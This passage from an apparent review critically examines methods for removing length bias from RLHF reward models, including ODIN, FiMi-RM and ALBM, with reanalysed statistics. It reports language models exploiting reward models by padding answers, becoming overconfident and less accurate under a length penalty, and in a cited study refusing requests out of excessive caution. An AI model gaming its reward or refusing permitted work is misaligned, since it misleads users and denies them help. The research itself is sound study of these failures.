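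*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference judgments, similarly instructs annotators to rate how verbose an answer is relative to what the prompt asked for. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question counts as succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and gives reasons counts as verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore receive different verbosity ratings if their prompts differ.

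The tests support parts of this account. Hu and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and human judges favoured fuller answers, and that GPT-4 penalised repetition and irrelevant detail. But they pooled results across 805 instructions of many kinds, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did the same with their 100 questions. The GSM8K test covers only problems with one right answer, and *One Bias After Another* acknowledges that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure on open-ended tasks. None of these studies compared the effects of padding on closed and open questions.

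Answers that differ in length but not in information are fairly easy to produce. *ConCISE* (2025) instructed GPT-4o to add filler and repetition to answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, while keeping every fact and adding no new ones. Three people then judged how concise the answers were, but not which they preferred.

The missing experiment would sort questions into factual lookups and open questions before anyone saw an answer. Each question would have three correct answers: a short one, a padded one that gives the same facts in more words, and a fuller one that is the same length as the padded one but gives more facts on the subject. Readers with no instructions about length would then choose between two answers at a time. If they care only about information that bears on the question, they should choose as follows.

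| Answers compared | Factual lookup | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Short v. padded | Short wins or ties | Short wins or ties |
| Padded v. fuller | Roughly a tie | Fuller wins |
| Short v. fuller | Short wins or ties | Fuller wins |

If readers preferred the padded answer to the short one on either kind of question, that would mean they like length itself or mistake padding for substance. If they preferred the fuller answer on lookups as well as open questions, that would mean they want more than the question literally asks for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between lookups and open questions, the experiment would need about 400 independent choices for each kind of question in each row of the table. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected only 300 judgments on wordiness, three for each question, which is too few to divide by type of question.

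## Reward models that correct for length in the same way for every query

Researchers have devised many corrections that take the bonus for length out of a reward model, and most of them ignore the query. The simplest is the length penalty, which Singhal and colleagues tried in 2023. It subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ × length(y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and λ is a constant that the developer chooses. An extra hundred tokens lowers the reward by the same amount whether the user asked for the name of a capital city or an explanation of inflation.

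### Early corrections

Singhal and colleagues also tried balancing the training data. They grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and the rejected answer, in steps of ten tokens. If, for example, the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size. After balancing, length alone predicts the chosen answer only half the time, which is no better than chance. In the WebGPT comparisons, where the longer answer was chosen 55.7% of the time, balancing discards at least 11% of the pairs.

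Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept all the data in *ODIN* and changed the reward model instead. They gave it two outputs, or heads, which produce a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. The sum of the two has to predict the human choice through the Bradley–Terry formula. Training also minimises

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This pushes the length score to follow length as closely as possible and the quality score to be unrelated to it. A further term keeps the two heads from relying on the same internal features. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q alone. Whatever made people choose longer answers goes with it, to the extent that it rose and fell with length.

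The length-controlled win rate corrects an evaluation rather than a reward model, but researchers now use it to judge most corrected reward models. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers to 805 instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to these verdicts:

P(model wins on x) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ(x))

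The term θ is the general difference in quality between the model and the reference, d is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of d. Because tanh levels off, a very large gap in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for one model handling difficult instructions better than the other, with γ(x) as the difficulty of instruction x. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities over the instructions when φ is set to zero. It estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the reference answers.

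The formula includes the instruction, through γ(x), but φ is the same for all 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues reported that the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters also favour longer answers, so GPT-4 had probably been rewarding length more than they do. But a metric that gives no credit for length can't show whether correcting a reward model has removed length that users wanted.

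### Fitting a curve and removing it

A fixed penalty per token assumes that the score rises with length in a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, dropped that assumption. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts by training an ordinary reward model and letting it acquire the usual taste for length. They then train a small second network whose only input is the number of tokens in an answer, adjusting it until its output, f(length), correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. Finally, they train the reward model further with a penalty for following that curve:

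loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + |ρ(r, f(length))|

The two networks take turns every eight steps, so the curve keeps up as the reward model changes.

The fitted curve rose steeply and almost linearly until about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases sloped slightly downwards. Compar:IA's votes had a similar pattern, with extra tokens counting for much more among shorter answers.

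The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on two language models, tested on about 5,000 pairs of answers from a set of Anthropic dialogues. People had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the pairs.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
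| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM narrowed the gap between the last two columns from 24 points to 8 on Qwen and from 33 to 3 on Gemma. Overall accuracy hardly changed. With 5,000 pairs, sampling error alone is about 0.65 points, so the apparent drop in accuracy on Qwen could be due to chance.

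Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers. With Qwen, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate against the starting model from 68.3% to 72.6% and cut the average answer from 148 tokens to 125. ODIN reached 71.4% with 115 tokens, but the difference in win rate is too small to separate the two methods on 805 instructions. FiMi-RM did better when the reward models relabelled 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. The trained Qwen model's answers fell from 254 tokens to 174, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2% and its ordinary win rate from 61.7% to 67.3%. The rise in the ordinary win rate is stronger evidence, because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers and these were much shorter.

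### Training on rewritten answers

Kim and colleagues kept the reward model's design but trained it on new examples. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the chosen answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some versions kept the meaning but changed the length, for instance by adding or deleting filler. Others kept the length but changed the content, for instance by removing or replacing details. This produced about 945,000 new comparisons.

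Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a shorter answer B. Kim and colleagues replace A with A′, which has A's meaning at B's length. If the model now scores B higher, they conclude that A had won because of its length, and they add the pair to the training data with B as the better answer. They also add a pair in which A beats A″, an equally long version of A with worse content. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of the rewrites at B's length reversed the model's ranking, and 47% of the pairs were biased by this measure.

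No person judged the new pairs. B is labeled the better answer because a reward model's preference switched to B after A was shortened. That label is correct only if shortening A kept everything a reader valued. If A restated a difficult idea to make it easier to follow, A′ could have the same meaning and still be worse than B, even though A was better than B.

Kim and colleagues tested both reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which voters had preferred a clearly shorter answer. The original model scored the voters' choice higher in 24.9% of these pairs, and the retrained one did so in 49.3%, about what random guessing would achieve. On RewardBench, a general test that also uses pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. The retrained model had largely lost its preference for length, but these results don't show that it had learned to judge anything else. The tests also didn't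 include a matching set of Arena pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, which would have shown whether retraining made the model undervalue length that voters wanted.

The language models trained on these scores improved much more than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Against answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, the length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% with the original reward model to 37.2% with the retrained one. The ordinary win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, even though the average answer was little more than half as long. A model trained with the researchers' own version of ODIN wrote answers about as short but won only 11.3% of comparisons, so shorter answers alone can't explain the improvement.

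### Editing the scores of a finished reward model

Retraining a large reward model is expensive, so some researchers correct its scores afterwards. *One Bias After Another* does this by removing a direction from the model's internal state. Just before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over verbose correct solutions to maths problems, subtract the average over concise correct solutions, and scale the difference to length one. The result is a direction p, called a probe, along which verbose and concise answers differ. They then compute the score from

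h′ = h − (p · h) p

which is h without its component along p.

On the GSM8K test of concise and verbose solutions, removing the length direction reduced both DeBERTa's preference for verbose solutions and the newer models' bias against them. It works in both cases because the operation is the same whether a model rewards or penalises length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

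The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, the answers picked after the correction beat those picked before it, with length-controlled win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. For AllenAI's model, the win rate was only 46.2%. On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the selected solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa, whose selections rose from 32.8% to 36.4% accuracy. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points for any of the newer models.

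For the AlpacaEval test, the researchers built a new probe from AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one built from maths problems. They acknowledge that the choice of probe data matters on open-ended prompts. A reward model may therefore represent length somewhat differently for different kinds of query, which would limit any correction based on a single direction.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fitted a smooth curve of score against length across many answers and subtracted it from the scores. When *Reward Bias Substitution* applied this correction to the same five reward models on AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers, but rose slightly among answers to the same prompt, from 0.103 to 0.116. One of the Skywork models went from mildly favouring longer answers (a correlation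 of 0.065) to penalising them (−0.138). On GSM8K, the AllenAI model's accuracy at picking correct solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The retest used one setting for all five models, and tuning it for each might have helped.

A correction can remove the correlation between length and score across prompts but leave one within individual prompts, because some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores. Suppose answers to one prompt are 50 or 100 words long and all score 1, while answers to another are 300 or 350 words long and all score 2. The reward model has no preference for length on either prompt. A line fitted to all four answers still rises by about 0.2 for every 50 words, so subtracting it makes the longer answer to each prompt score lower than the shorter one. If harder maths problems lead to longer solutions and lower scores, the line slopes downward and subtracting it adds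 a bonus for length. These two effects would explain why calibration left mostly negative correlations within AlpacaEval prompts and positive ones within GSM8K problems. The correlations within prompts are the ones that matter because training and selection compare answers to the same prompt.

### Length that people had reason to want

All these methods are designed to produce a score with little or no relation to length, which is the right target only if people have no good reason to prefer longer answers. Suppose a reward model's score rises by w(q) + b for every additional hundred words, where w(q) is the credit that readers would give on reflection for query q, and b is bias. The ideal correction would subtract only b. But preference data reflect only the total, so a correction that removes the overall relation between score and length subtracts b plus the average of w(q). This leaves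 query q with a credit of w(q) minus that average.

If w(q) is 0.8 for explanations and 0.1 for pointed questions, and the two are equally common, the average is 0.45. The corrected score then adds 0.35 for each extra hundred words in an explanation, less than half of what readers would add. It subtracts 0.35 for each extra hundred words in an answer to a pointed question, even though readers slightly liked the extra text. This calculation is exact for a per-word penalty but only a rough guide to the other methods. A uniform penalty preserves the difference of 0.7 between the two kinds of query. If training on the rewritten pairs taught the model to ignore length on every query, as intended, it would remove that difference.

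Bu and colleagues make the same objection, because they found that balancing and ODIN agreed less with human choices. Zhao and colleagues concede in their limitations that human preference may truly correlate with length, and they call for further investigation. They observe that people usually rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for a longer answer. FiMi-RM's curve depends only on the number of tokens, so it is the same for those users as for someone who only wants to know the date of an event.

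Even so, Zhao and colleagues defend FiMi-RM's loss of accuracy on pairs where people chose the longer answer. A rule that always picked the longer answer would get all of those pairs right, and 58% of the whole test set, regardless of what the answers said. On this view, part of the lost accuracy had only reflected a bias toward longer answers. They add that FiMi-RM still led to better answers in use.

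Behind this defence is a broader argument, that a reward model open to exploitation does more harm than one that is slightly less accurate. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a high score while penalising drift from the starting model. The policy (the trained language model) that does best under this objective writes answer y with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the penalty for drift. With β at 0.1, the WebGPT bonus of 0.23 for the longer answer multiplies its odds by about 10. A model that began by writing a long and a short version equally often would end up writing the long one 91% of the time. Errors without a simple pattern do less damage, because no single habit of writing raises the score on every prompt.

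Some evidence suggests that a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs only loosely predicts how well it performs in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues with four reward models. The one that scored highest on RewardBench, at 79.8%, produced the weakest language model, and one that scored 73.6% produced the strongest. The language models differed by only 1.2 points, though, and each came from a single run. A larger test by Wen and colleagues (2025), with ten reward models, found that accuracy and later performance had a rank correlation of 0.75 when the reward model picked among finished answers and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Accuracy clearly matters, but losing half a point of it could easily be acceptable.

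This is a good argument for removing b, even if accuracy falls somewhat. It doesn't show that a developer has to remove w(q) too. It also assumes that once longer answers stop getting higher rewards, the language model won't find something else that is just as easy to exploit.

### What happened to other biases

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested that assumption by adding a length penalty during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and scored its answers with a Skywork reward model. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The penalty was λ points per hundred tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting four times, for 600 steps.

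They then tested the models on other tasks. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with no answer options, and the models had to state their confidence in each answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A third task measured how often a model gave up a correct answer after the user questioned it, which is a sign of sycophancy.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
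| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers given up | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. With λ at 8, the models also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia, while their multiple-choice accuracy held steady. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% would mean that confidence was no better than a coin flip at telling them apart. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so reinforcement learning alone can't be the cause. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

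According to the paper, the language model could no longer raise its score by writing longer answers, so it began to sound more confident instead. Dropping hedges can raise the score in two ways, because it shortens the answer and because reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. *One Bias After Another* found that all five reward models it tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was introduced by "I'm not entirely sure".

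The figures only partly support this explanation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, because confidence rose 4 points and accuracy fell 15. The main harm was the drop in trivia accuracy, which greater confidence does not by itself explain. The researchers did not check whether the models refused more questions, or whether the reward model gave more credit for confidence in the trained models' answers. Trivia accuracy also varied considerably across the four runs at λ = 8, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52%.

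There was also little excess length for the penalty to remove. Without the penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens. At λ = 8, answers ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about pushing answers below their normal length than about trimming answers that training has lengthened. It used one reward model, one language model and one set of prompts.

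Penalising length could also change other biases. The researchers examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, after allowing for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, though it did not measurably do so in the training runs. Miao and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, used the same kind of penalty in a separate experiment, and their models came to refuse requests out of excessive caution.

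Researchers rarely look for such side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and finds none that reports enough to rule them out. Twelve show that the trained model's answers improved, but not whether other biases changed. Many of the rest rely on tests with fixed sets of answers, and the paper proves that no such test is sufficient. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same test data, which differ only in the language model at the start of training. In these cases, removing the length term changes the true quality of the trained model's answers by

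−c / β

where c is the correlation between length and quality among the starting model's answers. If c is −0.5, quality improves. If c is 0.5, quality falls by the same amount, and the test data are identical in both cases. Nobody in this example values length for its own sake. The bonus was simply steering the model towards longer answers, which happened to be better.

The proof uses a single prompt, but c very likely varies between queries. It is probably positive for explanations and close to zero or negative for factual lookups. The same correction could then improve answers to lookups while making explanations worse, and the win rate averaged over all prompts might not change.

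## A reward model that weights length by the query

Bu and colleagues tried to keep the length readers wanted by making the weight given to length depend on the prompt. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), separates a length score from a quality score, as ODIN does. ODIN discards the length score after training, but ALBM multiplies it by a number calculated from the prompt and adds it back.

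### How ALBM computes a score

ALBM starts from a language model, in the main experiments Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained on conversations that users had shared. The language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and three linear heads each turn such a list into a single number. The quality head gives q(x, y) and the length head gives l(x, y), both from the prompt x and the answer y. The third head is the prompt gate, which reads only the prompt and gives p(x). The final score is

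r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) × l(x, y)

The gate depends only on the prompt, but it does not cancel out when the model compares two answers, because it multiplies the difference between their length scores.

In this invented example, a long answer has a quality score of 0.8 and a length score of 1.5, while a short answer to the same prompt has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0.5. The short answer is slightly better on quality alone. The table compares the two answers at three values of the gate.

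| Gate p(x) | Score of long answer | Score of short answer | Predicted chance that people choose the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 48% |
| −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 35% |

A well-trained gate might output 0.6 for a question about how vaccines work and 0.1 for one about the boiling point of ethanol. The published formulas don't require the gate to be positive, so the length weight can change sign. But a multiplier cannot by itself make the reward peak at, say, 150 words.

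In ALBM, the gate, the quality head and the length head all take the prompt as input. An ordinary reward model does too, so it could already learn to reward length more on requests for explanations than on factual lookups. ALBM uses a separate component, the gate, to model that dependence, and experiments are needed to show whether this helps.

### The four losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The main one is the ranking loss, which applies the usual Bradley–Terry penalty to the combined score. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, it is

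L_R = −log σ( q(x, y⁺) + p(x) × l(x, y⁺) − q(x, y⁻) − p(x) × l(x, y⁻) )

In the published version, the bracket after σ closes too early, which leaves the rejected answer's score outside the sigmoid. This must be a misprint. If the gate is 0.6 and a person chose the long answer in the example, the printed formula takes the logarithm of σ(1.7) − 1.3, which is about −0.45 and has no real logarithm. With the whole difference inside the sigmoid, the loss is −log σ(0.4), or 0.51.

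Training adjusts the gate, p(x), to reduce this loss. Raising p(x) reduces the loss when people choose the answer with the higher length score, and lowering it reduces the loss when they choose the other answer. In the example, with the gate at 0.6, the upward push on the gate is 0.40 if people choose the long answer, and the downward push is 0.60 if they choose the short one. Over many pairs, the gate should rise for prompts worded like those on which longer answers won by more than their quality explains.

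The second loss makes the quality head and the length head each predict the human choice alone:

L_DR = −log σ( q(x, y⁺) − q(x, y⁻) ) − log σ( l(x, y⁺) − l(x, y⁻) )

If the person chose the long answer in the example, the penalty is 0.80 for the quality head and 0.31 for the length head.

The third loss, L_EL, is the one that ODIN uses to tie the length score to length and keep the quality score unrelated to it. The fourth, L_IL, is the size of the dot product of the two heads' weights. It is zero when the heads rely on perpendicular directions in the language model's internal state. Perpendicular weights do not guarantee unrelated scores, since the features they pick up may themselves be correlated, so this loss only supplements the third. The total is

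L = L_R + λ₁ L_DR + λ₂ L_EL + λ₃ L_IL

Bu and colleagues don't give the values of the three coefficients, which matter because the second and third losses train the length head to do different things. The third trains its score to follow length as closely as possible, while the second trains it to favour the chosen answer, which was the shorter one in about 44% of WebGPT pairs. The length head could partly do both by following length more closely on some prompts than on others, and it would then perform part of the gate's function. It could also pick up signs of quality, so l is not a pure measure of length.

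### Results on the WebGPT comparisons

Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model and with two corrections that ignore the query, balancing and ODIN. A failure is a pair in which the reward model scored the rejected answer higher. The correlation is the Spearman rank correlation between score and length.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, "length-sensitive" pairs | Failures, "length-neutral" pairs |
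|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.23% | 0.51 | 19.45% | 64.16% |
| Balancing | 59.06% | −0.11 | 44.31% | 37.21% |
| ODIN | 57.92% | −0.07 | 45.08% | 39.05% |
| ALBM | 63.18% | −0.02 | 30.49% | 46.55% |

ALBM was the most accurate of the four, 4 to 5 points ahead of the other corrections and about 1 point ahead of the ordinary model. Bu and colleagues describe its loss on the length-sensitive pairs as minimal, but the failure rate on those pairs rose from 19% to 30%.

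ALBM's failure rates show that it does not ignore length, although the correlation of −0.02 suggests that it does. If people chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, as Singhal and colleagues found for this dataset, those rates mean that ALBM scored the longer answer higher in about 59% of pairs, compared with 73% for the ordinary model and about 48% for balancing and ODIN. As with post-hoc calibration, the correlation across prompts is a poor guide to the preference within them, and the two can even move in opposite directions. When *One Bias After Another* removed the length direction from reward models, the correlation across prompts rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for one model, even though the average correlation among answers to the same prompt weakened.

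### What the two subsets measure

Bu and colleagues treat the last two columns of the table as results for two kinds of query, but the labels show only which answer won. If the same question appeared in two pairs, it could be labeled length-sensitive in one and length-neutral in the other.

The columns would look much the same if all queries were alike. Suppose a reward model decides a share k of pairs by length alone, always choosing the longer answer, and judges the rest by content, with the same accuracy a whether the longer or the shorter answer is the better one. Its failure rates are then

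length-sensitive: (1 − k)(1 − a)

length-neutral: k + (1 − k)(1 − a)

The gap between the two rates is k, so relying less on length raises failures on the first subset and lowers them on the second, even if the queries do not differ. Solving for k and a gives a negative k for balancing and ODIN, which means that in this calculation a small share of pairs goes to the shorter answer.

| Reward model | Pairs decided by length | Accuracy on the other pairs |
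|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45%, for the longer answer | 65% |
| Balancing | 7%, for the shorter answer | 60% |
| ODIN | 6%, for the shorter answer | 58% |
| ALBM | 16%, for the longer answer | 64% |

On this simple account, ALBM judges content about as well as the ordinary model and relies on length less often. Reducing the ordinary model's k from 45% to 16%, with a unchanged, gives predicted failure rates of 30% and 46%, almost exactly ALBM's 30% and 47%. Accuracy also improves, because judging by content is right more often (65%) than choosing the longer answer (55.7%). The gate may be why ALBM relies less on length, but these failure rates give no evidence that it relies on length more for the queries where it should.

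Balancing and ODIN also rely on length less often, and by this calculation they are worse at judging content. Balancing trains on fewer pairs, and both methods may remove information that correlates with length. ALBM's advantage over them could therefore come from keeping part of the length score, which a fixed multiplier would also do.

Zhao and colleagues split their test pairs by the same rule when they evaluated FiMi-RM, but they treated the gap between the two subsets as a measure of length bias. This interpretation is safer because it doesn't depend on any claim about the questions.

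An appendix to Bu and colleagues' paper has the same weakness. They plot score against length in each subset and find that the ordinary model gives longer answers higher scores in both, while ODIN's scores hardly change with length in either. They conclude that both models depart from genuine human preferences under some conditions. But the sorting produced the human preference in each subset, and if the two subsets contained similar questions, one would expect a model to behave similarly in both.

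### Rates that do not fit one test set

The results also contain an arithmetical puzzle. Overall accuracy has to be the average of the accuracies on the two subsets, weighted by their sizes. If s is the share of length-sensitive pairs,

accuracy = s × (1 − length-sensitive failure rate) + (1 − s) × (1 − length-neutral failure rate)

Solving each row of the results for s gives 59.0% for the ordinary model, 52.5% for balancing, 50.2% for ODIN and 60.6% for ALBM. These values should be the same if the test set is the same, and the rates have enough decimal places to rule out rounding as the cause of the differences. Perhaps the rates came from different samples or different stages of training. Bu and colleagues don't mention the discrepancy.

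It doesn't clearly favour ALBM. If the same share is applied to both models' failure rates, ALBM leads the ordinary model by 3.2 points at a share of 50.2%, 1.7 points at Singhal and colleagues' figure of 55.7%, and 0.3 points at 60.6%. The published lead of 0.95 points is within this range, but its second decimal place means little when the rows are inconsistent about the data.

### How much the accuracy gain shows

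Overall accuracy is better evidence for the gate because it doesn't depend on the labels. If a number calculated from the prompt alone improves predictions on new pairs, the prompt contains some information about how much length matters.

The gain of 0.95 points is small, though, and Bu and colleagues report neither the size of the test set nor a margin of error. If they held out a tenth of the roughly 19,600 comparisons, the gain amounts to about 19 pairs. The two models' failure rates differ by 11 points on one subset and 18 on the other, so the models must disagree on at least 14% of pairs. With a test set of that size, the standard error of the gain is at least 0.8 points, so a gain this small could easily be chance.

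Singhal and colleagues obtained as large a gain on the same data with a method that has no gate and makes no explicit use of length. They added artificial pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a chosen answer to a different question. This raised accuracy from 61.5% to 62.5% and cut the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.72 to 0.35. Their attempt at balancing reached only 52.6%, compared with 59.1% for Bu and colleagues. The two groups used different base models and training settings, which evidently affect accuracy by more than the one percentage point separating ALBM from an ordinary reward model.

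Bu and colleagues do not report training the same model with p(x) fixed at one value for every prompt, which would have isolated the gate's effect. If the fixed version were just as accurate, the benefit would come from keeping some of the length score. They also do not report results with the gate's values shuffled among the prompts after training, or list the questions with the highest and lowest values.

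### Four Reddit forums

The comparison across Reddit forums is better designed because it groups queries by where people posted them rather than by which answer won. Bu and colleagues sampled posts from four forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, in SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts and replies in which readers' votes stand in for ratings. For each forum, they measured how strongly people's ratings correlated with reply length and how strongly length affected each reward model's output.

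For the second measure, they changed the lengths of the replies. In one version of each pair, the chosen reply was longer and the rejected one shorter than before, and in the other version it was the reverse. They define

Length Effect = | accuracy (chosen lengthened, rejected shortened) − accuracy (chosen shortened, rejected lengthened) |

A model that was right on 80% of pairs in the first version and 50% in the second would have a Length Effect of 0.30. A model that ignored length would score zero.

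The ordinary model had a high Length Effect in all four forums, and ODIN had a lower one. Bu and colleagues report that ALBM's Length Effect varied between forums and followed the human correlations more closely. This is the most direct evidence that ALBM adapts to the query. It also tests the model on new material, since ALBM had learned from WebGPT's questions, not from these forums.

However, four forums can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a model whose Length Effect was unrelated to human ratings would still match the human order one time in 24, and come close more often. Bu and colleagues judge the match from a graph and give no measure of how close it is. The graph also plots the human correlations and the Length Effect on separate scales, so it can show whether the two rise and fall together but not whether ALBM gives length the right weight.

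Because the definition uses an absolute value, a model that strongly preferred short replies would get the same score as one that strongly preferred long ones, so the measure can't reveal a change of sign. The human correlations keep their sign, and all appear to be positive. On that evidence, people in these forums preferred longer replies to varying degrees, as the varying weight hypothesis predicts.

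Bu and colleagues don't explain how they lengthened and shortened the replies. Cutting a reply may remove its most useful sentence, and a model that then scores it lower is responding to content. The forums are also divided by subject, not by kind of request. Someone on the cooking forum may want a single temperature or an account of how gluten develops, so a difference between cooking and legal advice doesn't show whether the gate can distinguish these two kinds of request. The comparison doesn't show that the gate caused ALBM's variation either, since the other two heads also read the prompt.

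### Language models trained on the scores

Bu and colleagues then used each reward model to train Vicuna-7B with reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting answers with those of the model trained on the ordinary reward model. The paper gives no unit for answer length, but it is presumably tokens.

| Trained with | Average length | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
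| No reinforcement learning | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Ordinary reward model | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balancing | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Training with the ordinary reward model lengthened answers by 63 tokens, and ALBM cut that growth by about half. ALBM's answers won more often than they lost even though they were shorter than the answers they were compared with, so a judge's bias toward longer answers can't explain the result. But that bias could explain why ODIN and balancing did worse than ALBM, since their answers were even shorter. Bu and colleagues don't correct the win rates for length.

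The test probably used only 100 prompts, half of them length-sensitive and half length-neutral. The paper also gives the rates separately for each group, and all 24 of those figures are even-numbered percentages, as they would be with 50 prompts per group. The overall rates are exact averages of the two groups' rates, so the groups were the same size. On 100 prompts, ALBM would have won 37 comparisons and lost 28. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in three.

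Bu and colleagues stress that ALBM did well on both groups, winning 40% and losing 30% on length-sensitive data, and winning 34% and losing 26% on length-neutral data. ODIN won 26% and lost 40% on length-sensitive data, and won 30% and lost 22% on length-neutral data. Their argument predicts this pattern for ODIN, but each group is too small to establish the pattern. The labels are also harder to justify here than in the accuracy test. The trained models write new answers that no person has compared, so a prompt's label can come only from which of two other answers won an earlier comparison.

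Bu and colleagues measure what happens after training, but they report only length and win rates, and only for one starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing such a correction on at least two different starting models and reporting changes in confidence and sycophancy as well as length. We don't know whether ALBM's answers became more confident as they became shorter.

### Other data and other base models

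ALBM does not consistently outperform the ordinary reward model. Bu and colleagues tested the reward models on two other datasets and trained new versions on two other base models, apparently with the WebGPT data.

| Test | Ordinary | Balancing | ODIN | ALBM | ALBM minus ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 62.23% | 59.06% | 57.92% | 63.18% | +0.95 |
| Anthropic dialogues, Vicuna-7B | 63.40% | 63.26% | 63.06% | 65.13% | +1.73 |
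| Stack Exchange, Vicuna-7B | 60.73% | 54.20% | 54.40% | 59.06% | −1.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.51% | 60.95% | 60.21% | 63.27% | −1.24 |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.28% | 57.62% | 58.73% | 62.94% | −0.34 |

ALBM beat balancing and ODIN in all five tests. Against the ordinary model, it won two and lost three, with an average difference of −0.1 points. The "substantial accuracy gains" that Bu and colleagues report across base models are therefore gains only over balancing and ODIN.

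The paper argues that earlier corrections lose accuracy because they treat every query alike. If so, a model that weights length by the query should be at least as accurate as one with no correction, but ALBM was less accurate on both other base models. It did reduce the correlation between score and length in every test, for example from 0.66 to 0.32 on the Anthropic dialogues and from 0.44 to 0.26 with Llama 3. A developer who wants shorter answers may accept losing a point of accuracy for that. These results make ALBM a milder correction than the other two, and a fixed multiplier might have done the same.

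Bu and colleagues list as limitations that they used few datasets and that, in preliminary experiments, length exploitation did not occur with some combinations of model and data. They suspect that it depends on the training data, method and architecture together, and they call for research into which combinations are vulnerable. Vicuna-13B may be a mild case, since its ordinary reward model had a correlation with length of only 0.27, about half that of the 7B version, and ALBM lowered it only to 0.22. They don't discuss how they divided the data or the lack of a test with a fixed gate.

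### Later uses

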